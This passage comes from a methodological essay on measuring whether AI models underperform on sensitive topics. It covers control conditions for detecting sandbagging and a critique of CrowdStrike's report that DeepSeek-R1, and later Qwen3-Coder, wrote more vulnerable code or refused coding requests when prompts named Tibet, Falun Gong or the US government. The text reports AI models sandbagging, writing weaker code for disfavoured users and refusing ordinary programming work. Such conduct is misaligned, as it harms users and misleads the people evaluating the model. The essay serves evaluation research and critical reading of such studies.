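| Filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 3.56 | 4.53 |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 3.50 | 3.93 |

Biology resembles medicine more closely than general knowledge does, so many evaluators would choose it as the control. Using biology instead of general knowledge makes the differential a third smaller with filtering alone, but only about a tenth smaller with suppression during training. How far the damage spreads depends on the method, which an outside evaluator usually doesn't know.

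If the topic lowers the sensitive score by *T* points and the control score by a fraction *k* of that, the differential is

*T* − *kT* = (1 − *k*)*T*

A 12-point effect produces a differential of 6 points when *k* is a half and zero when *k* is 1. Cedar comes close to the second case. It underperformed on so many tests that its score on a harmless topic would probably have dropped too, and a differential near zero would not have shown whether it was sandbagging.

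### When the control reproduces the drop

A dispute about scientific productivity involves the same problem. One group of researchers found that scientists publish more after they start using language models, dating each author's first use from the first abstract that a detector flagged as partly machine-written. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet objected that this rule creates a rise by itself. The month before the first flag never contains a flagged abstract, so it tends to be a month with few papers, and later months look productive in comparison. When the critics used placebo flags that carried no information about language models, output seemed to rise similarly.

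Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, reply that a matching placebo doesn't prove there is no effect. Authors who write a lot are more likely to be flagged by any method. The placebo group therefore contained roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as many real users of language models as chance would predict, and if using the models does raise output, some of that rise would show up in the placebo result. When the researchers assigned random flags at the detector's overall rate, output in the months after the first flag was still about 13% higher with the detector's flags than with the random ones.

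They are defending their own paper, concede that the dating rule inflates the result, and don't claim that language models caused the rise. But their argument about placebos also applies to AI evaluations. If a Tibetan line lowers the coding score as much as a Uyghur line, the model may be reacting to neither group or to both. An equivalence test can show that the two drops are nearly the same size, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

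### Topics with no harmless twin

Some topics have no harmless counterpart of equal difficulty. For example, few documents exist about a famine that a government has hidden for decades, and any harmless event with as few documents is likely to be much less important.

The evaluator can compare the suspected model with one that nobody suspects of the behaviour. Suppose the suspected model scores 61% on the famine questions and 74% on a harmless set, while the comparison model scores 70% and 75%. The gaps are 13 and 5 points, which leaves 8 points to be explained by something peculiar to the suspected model. This works even if the famine questions are harder, as long as the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points.

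That is still a strong assumption if one model was trained on much more text about the famine. The best comparison is the same model without the suspected intervention, as in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, but few outside evaluators have access to one. An unrelated model can be misleading. Taylor and colleagues' second team used a reference model it knew to be honest to judge how much a change of prompt should improve an honest model's score. This misled the team because different honest models responded to different prompts. One of the five suspect models was the reference model itself, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of that size to be more capable, so it found the model's mistakes suspicious.

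### Bounds from several controls

When no control is fully convincing, the evaluator can report a range. In the invented example with the Uyghur line, the close control (Tibetan exiles) gave 1 point and the distant one (beekeepers) gave 12. If the only problem is that the close control removes too much and the distant one too little, the effect of belonging to a group that Beijing opposes is between 1 and 12 points.

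A better control can narrow the range. With the flood survivors' 4 points as the upper end, the range becomes 1 to 4 points, provided that hardship accounts for most of the gap between the exiles and the beekeepers. Each end also has a sampling error of several points on 100 tasks, so the evaluator would need many more tasks before reporting a range this narrow.

Sometimes only one end of the range is available. In one analysis, Kusumegi and colleagues compared users of language models with a group that included future users. If the models raise output, those future users also raise the control group's average. The researchers therefore treat the remaining difference, about 7%, as a lower bound on the association. A differential against a contaminated control is also a lower bound, provided that the topic moves both scores in the same direction and the conditions don't differ in anything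 else that lowers the sensitive score. If the harmless line raised the model's score, the differential could be larger than the real effect.

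## Reporting a spike: DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

In November 2025, the US security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive topics made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. Newspapers, security companies and a member of Congress repeated the finding. CrowdStrike published its method and the full list of phrases it tested, but only a few of the rates, so readers have to judge for themselves how strong the evidence is.

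The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories, such as database access and cryptography. The system prompt, a standing instruction given to the model before the user's request, began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". The researchers then added a context ("for a financial institution"), a geopolitical setting ("based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a religious movement that China bans), or both. This gave 121 versions of the system prompt, including one with nothing added. They ran each task five times with each version, for a total of 250 responses per version and 30,250 per model.

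A language model graded each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human analyst also graded 85 randomly chosen responses, and the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. With a sample that small, its true accuracy could be from about 83% to 95%. Errors that are equally common in both conditions make a difference look smaller, so they wouldn't create a spike. But the grader could create one if seeing the sensitive phrase changed how often it made errors, and CrowdStrike doesn't report whether it saw the phrase.

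CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added context and in 27.2% when the code was "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". The code was also significantly less secure when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong. The model refused 45% of the Falun Gong requests, often after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model without DeepSeek's app or API, so no outside filter could have caused these refusals.

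### The rate without Tibet

The prompts behind the 19% and 27.2% figures differ in two ways, because the second mentions both an industrial control system and Tibet. These systems run equipment such as pumps and power stations, and a model might write different code for one wherever it is located.

CrowdStrike's list implies that it also ran the missing conditions. It contains 13 named organisations, 12 contexts and 9 geopolitical settings, counting "none" as one of the contexts and one of the settings. The total of 121 versions works out if each organisation appeared alone and every context appeared with every setting:

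13 + 12 × 9 = 121

The researchers therefore apparently tested the control system with no location and with "based in the USA". They published neither rate in November.

One of the two had already appeared in the press. In September 2025, *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* in Tom's Hardware reported that 22.8% of the code for an industrial control system had flaws when the prompt mentioned no group. *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*, by midian182, gives the same figure, and The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* rounds it to 23%. All three relied on the same Washington Post article, so they don't independently confirm the figure.

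The September and November figures probably come from the same experiment. Both sets include the 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong, and 22.8% and 27.2% correspond exactly to 57 and 68 responses out of 250. CrowdStrike also discussed the research at its Fal.Con 2025 conference, where it recorded the podcast episode *Prompted to Fail* (2025). If the figures do belong together, the missing control changes the result considerably:

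| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet, minus nothing added | 8.2 points | 1 to 16 |
| Control system in Tibet, minus control system alone | 4.4 points | −3 to 12 |

Mentioning a control system accounts for 3.8 of the 8.2 points. The remaining 4.4 points could be due to mentioning Tibet or to chance.

The intervals treat the 250 responses in each condition as independent. On that assumption, the first difference is about 2.2 standard errors and the second about 1.1. The true standard errors could be larger or smaller, because the responses cover only 50 tasks and both conditions use the same tasks. CrowdStrike could calculate the true standard errors from its results for each task.

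A prompt with nothing added may be an unfair control for other reasons too. *The Language of Security* (2026) cites earlier studies in which adding security requirements or secure-coding guidelines to a prompt measurably reduced insecure code, and it investigates whether sentence structure also matters. The words "industrial control system" aren't a security requirement, but they may signal what kind of code the user expects.

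"Based in the USA" would be a better control, although not a neutral one. According to midian182, DeepSeek wrote its most secure code for projects in the United States, so a gap between Tibet and the USA could mean the model does worse for Tibet, better for the USA, or both. One proposed explanation for the spike is that the training data contains poorer code from some regions. "Based in Bhutan" would help test this because Bhutan, like Tibet, is in the Himalayas and has few programmers, but it has much less political significance in China.

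### The Islamic State result

The largest published effect was for the Islamic State, a group that is sensitive almost everywhere. According to Tom's Hardware, 42.1% of the code had flaws when the control system was for the Islamic State, 19.3 points more than with no group named. The model refused 61% of requests for that group.

Chance is a much weaker explanation here. No whole number of responses out of 250 gives 42.1%, so the rate may cover only the requests that the model answered. If it answered about 98, the difference would still be 3.4 standard errors, although the refusals may have changed the mix of tasks.

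This result also makes the political explanation less certain. Many countries besides China ban the Islamic State, and a model from anywhere might write worse code for a terrorist group. To show that DeepSeek-R1 reacts specifically to Chinese politics, CrowdStrike would need a clear effect for groups that only Beijing opposes. Falun Gong and the Uyghurs would be good tests, but CrowdStrike published no vulnerability rate for either.

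The refusals also make the Falun Gong result harder to interpret. Suppose the model refused 112 of 250 requests and wrote 38 vulnerable programs. That is 28% of the 138 programs it wrote, well above the 19% baseline, but 15% of all requests, which is below the baseline.

### Relative and absolute increases

CrowdStrike describes the rise from 19% to 27.2% as "almost 50%". The difference is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. In 250 responses, that is 20 or 21 more vulnerable programs. Relative to the control system alone, the increase is only 19%.

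A relative increase can't be interpreted without its baseline. A rise from 2% to 3% and a rise from 40% to 60% are both 50% increases, but the first adds one vulnerable program per 100 and the second adds 20. Evaluators can report the relative increase if they give both rates next to it.

Press reports exaggerated the figures further. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* described an increase in the number of bugs, but CrowdStrike's 19% and 27.2% are shares of responses that were vulnerable, regardless of how many flaws each had. "Injects" also suggests a deliberate act. The Tom's Hardware headline applied "nearly twice as many flaws" to the Islamic State, Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan, although the article reported a doubling only for the Islamic State. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* misreported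 the 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong as refusals on half of all politically sensitive prompts.

### The controls that CrowdStrike did have

CrowdStrike also compared DeepSeek-R1 with two Western open models and with a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. The smaller model showed much the same pattern, often more strongly. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the Western models didn't show the bias in the same way.

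This counts against the idea that the sensitive phrases make the tasks harder for every model. But readers can't tell how much the other models' rates changed, because CrowdStrike published only their baselines. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives one of these baselines as 16%. If that model's rate rose to 21% with the Tibet prompt, its increase would be 5 points, compared with 8.2 for DeepSeek-R1, and the difference between the two increases could easily be chance.

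Some of the altered prompts could also serve as a reference distribution. Of the 120, 36 mention either no geopolitical setting or only the USA. A few of these are not politically neutral, such as the one for "a cybersecurity company tracking Chinese hackers", but most should be harmless. CrowdStrike could publish the rates for these 36 prompts without running the model again, and readers could then see whether 27.2% stands out.

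In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 a prompt that asked for a web application and included several sensitive phrases about Uyghurs. The model built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel but left out authentication, so anyone could open the panel and see the users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the attempts, the site protected passwords badly or not at all.

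CrowdStrike then asked DeepSeek-R1 for a football fan club's website. It had some flaws too, but CrowdStrike describes them as much less severe. This is the right kind of control, because both requests are for a community website. But CrowdStrike gives no flaw rate or number of attempts for the football site, so the comparison is anecdotal. A matched comparison would also need both requests to list the same features, because a sign-up form and an administrator's panel create more opportunities for security flaws than a simple page of fixtures.

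### One example out of 121

Uren, writing for the legal and security publication Lawfare, suspects that CrowdStrike picked particularly bad results. He points out that the company gives a rate for one very specific scenario, a control system in Tibet, but not for Tibet in other contexts or for Taiwan or Hong Kong. He assumes those rates were lower.

This is a serious complaint because there are so many comparisons. If none of the 120 altered prompts had any effect, about six would still differ significantly from the baseline at the 5% level, and about three of those would be increases. These chance results would also tend to look political, because 84 of the 120 prompts (70%) contain one of the seven sensitive settings.

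Picking a high result also exaggerates its size. Suppose every prompt had a true vulnerability rate of 19%. With 250 independent responses per prompt, the highest of the 120 measured rates would typically be about 25%. If the true rate were 21%, which is compatible with a measured baseline of 19%, the highest would typically be 27% or 28%. The Tibet figure could therefore appear even if no phrase had any effect.

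Chance alone doesn't explain the whole pattern. The Islamic State figure is far too high for that, and CrowdStrike reports that several sensitive phrases had significant effects. Chance would also be a poor explanation if nearly all the Falun Gong prompts had raised the rate and nearly all the American ones had not, even if no single prompt stood out. Readers need the other rates to check this.

One solution is to require stronger evidence from each prompt. Dividing the 5% threshold by 120 gives about 0.04%, so a difference would need to be about 3.5 standard errors, or 13 to 14 points in this study, to count as significant. That guards against false alarms but would miss most effects of 8 points.

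A better solution is to combine the contexts. CrowdStrike apparently tested Tibet in 12 contexts, for a total of 3,000 responses, and tested the USA in the same 12. If the responses were independent, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 1 point, compared with almost 4 for a single context. The evaluator would choose this comparison before looking at the data and report the individual contexts as supporting detail.

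### Two failed replications

Kroiz and Singh, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, tried to reproduce the result. They ran 20 tasks five times with each of two of the prominent sensitive phrases and a control. A language model graded the code from 1 to 5, as in the original study, and Kroiz and Singh counted scores of 3 or more as vulnerable. They saw no noticeable difference between the three conditions. Replacing the scale with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code was open to a particular attack, did not change this result.

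They then used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests that CrowdStrike helped create. A program checks the model's code for known weaknesses, so the result doesn't depend on a language-model grader. They again saw no noticeable difference. The model also solved ordinary programming problems normally, even when they made the prompts much more hostile to the Chinese government.

These tests were too small to rule out an 8-point effect. With 100 independent responses in each condition, a real increase from 19% to 27.2% would be statistically significant only about 28% of the time. If all 282 samples ran in each condition, the chance would be about 64%. Raising it to 80% would take about 410 responses per condition. Detecting the 4.4-point difference between Tibet and no location would take about 1,500.

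In one run, the vulnerability rate was 85% before any sensitive phrase appeared, which left little room for an increase. If a phrase multiplied the odds of vulnerable code as much as in CrowdStrike's example, the rate would rise only to 90%. If it instead made the same share of secure programs vulnerable, about one in ten, the rate would rise only to 86.5%. A 43% relative increase would be impossible because it would take the rate above 100%.

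One commenter suspected the grader at first, but read some of the responses and concluded that the code was insecure. The 85% may therefore reflect the choice of tasks or the threshold for "vulnerable" more than bad grading. CrowdStrike doesn't say which scores it counted as vulnerable, so nobody outside the company can reproduce its 19% exactly. Kroiz and Singh also mention the missing details, and say that they lack a security background and may have designed their grader badly.

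Another discrepancy is hard to explain by small samples. On one set of programming problems, Kroiz and Singh told the model that it was working for a Falun Gong company with an ideological mission, and it began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with a Falun Gong terrorist group. If the model refused 45% of the time, as it did in CrowdStrike's tests, even 10 requests in a row without a refusal would happen only about once in 400 attempts. The two setups must have differed in some way that affected refusals, perhaps in the type of task, the wording or the model version.

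The refusals would therefore be a good first check for anyone who tries again. A setup that reproduces the 45% refusal rate but shows no change in code security would count against CrowdStrike's claim, if it had enough responses. If a setup can't reproduce the refusals, its failure to find a much smaller effect is only weak evidence against the claim.

The researchers who compared malicious and harmless users also report that they couldn't reproduce CrowdStrike's finding. They mention this only in passing, so it is hard to judge how much weight to give the failed attempt.

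### The same problems with Qwen3-Coder

Two companies later reported similar spikes in Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The consulting firm Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials on five models in May 2026. The firm reports in *What's in America's Code?* (2026) that one Chinese model produced 130% more vulnerabilities when told it was coding for the US government. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) identifies the model as Qwen3-Coder and the task as an internal administrator's console, requested by either a generic user or a US government agency.

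The 130% increase could be from 1 flaw to 2.3 or from 10 to 23. It may also reflect program length. The model might add audit logs and several levels of access for a government agency, and a longer program can contain more flaws even if its code is no worse line by line. A prompt that specifies a Brazilian government agency would be a better control than one for a generic user.

Booz Allen also reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government. According to Fox News, the increases were 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax and 5% for DeepSeek. Counting all three equally makes the pattern look more consistent than it is. The refusal test had a better control because it included identical tasks about Russia, which the Chinese models completed even though they refused the ones on subjects sensitive in China.

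Hirundo, a company that modifies models to remove unwanted behaviour, compared two closely matched cues. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reports that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application "for a US defense contractor" than "for a Chinese defense contractor". Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US*, repeats the relative figure. The Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) gives the rates as 70% and 59%, a difference of 11 percentage points. With 100 independent applications in each condition, that difference would be 1.6 standard errors, and with 400 it would be 3.3.

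The two phrases are almost identical, so length and tone can't explain much of the difference. But neither country is neutral for a Chinese model. It might write worse code for Americans or better code for Chinese customers, and testing a Brazilian defence contractor would help distinguish these explanations. Luria also reports a 27% increase for the US contractor over a neutral customer, but in a test that added a security instruction to the prompt. Running all three customers with and without that instruction would make the two results comparable.

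Hirundo reports that the gaps disappeared after it removed the model's political alignment, and that on ten other tasks the model still built working applications as often as before. This is more direct evidence of a political cause than the original gap. However, Hirundo sells this kind of modification, and retraining for any purpose might change how the model reacts to such phrases. Retraining a second copy on something unrelated would show whether removing the political alignment mattered.

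### What to publish

A report of a spike should give the baseline, control and sensitive rates together, with the number of requests and refusals behind each. For CrowdStrike's Tibet example, the table would look like this:

| Added to the prompt | Requests | Refusals | Vulnerable programs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | Not published | 47 or 48 | 19% |
| Control system | 250 | Not published | 57 | 22.8% |
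| Control system in the USA | 250 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Control system in Tibet | 250 | Not published | 68 | 27.2% |
| Tibet, all 12 contexts | 3,000 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| USA, all 12 contexts | 3,000 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The counts of vulnerable programs are calculated from the percentages, assuming each rate covers all 250 responses. The second row comes from the September press reports.

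The differential, here 4.4 points (95% interval −3 to 12) against the control system alone, belongs directly under the table with its interval. An appendix should list the same figures for all 121 versions, including those that showed no effect, and state which comparisons the researchers planned in advance. It should also include the tasks, the grader's instructions and the score at which code counts as vulnerable, since Kroiz and Singh had to guess at such details.

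The headline should give both rates and identify the matched control. On the published evidence, it could accurately say, "DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27% of tests for a control system in Tibet, compared with 23% when no location was given." The first paragraph should say that a difference of this size could be due to chance. A headline about the Islamic State could compare 42% with 23%, with the 61% refusal rate in the next sentence.

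The vulnerability rates can't show what anyone intended, so a headline about motive would need different evidence. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause is emergent misalignment, in which training for one narrow purpose causes bad behaviour elsewhere. The model may have learned to associate names such as "Falun Gong" with negative qualities, which then affected its code. But Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, called the model a "Loyal Language Model" in a statement quoted by Underhill (2025) in *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*. Uren reports that the congressman Darin LaHood went further and cited the research as proof that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine US national security.

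### Questions to ask about a reported spike

- What were the two rates? If the report gives only "50% more", the increase could be one case in 100 or 20.
- Was the comparison a prompt with nothing added, or a harmless topic in the same wording?
- How many different tasks and responses are behind each rate?
- How many topics or phrases did the researchers test, and where are the results for the others?
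- Did refusals count as failures, as successes or not at all?
- Could the grader see the sensitive phrase?
- Did other models show the same change with the same prompts? Their baselines alone don't answer this.
- Has anyone repeated the test with enough responses to detect an effect of the reported size?
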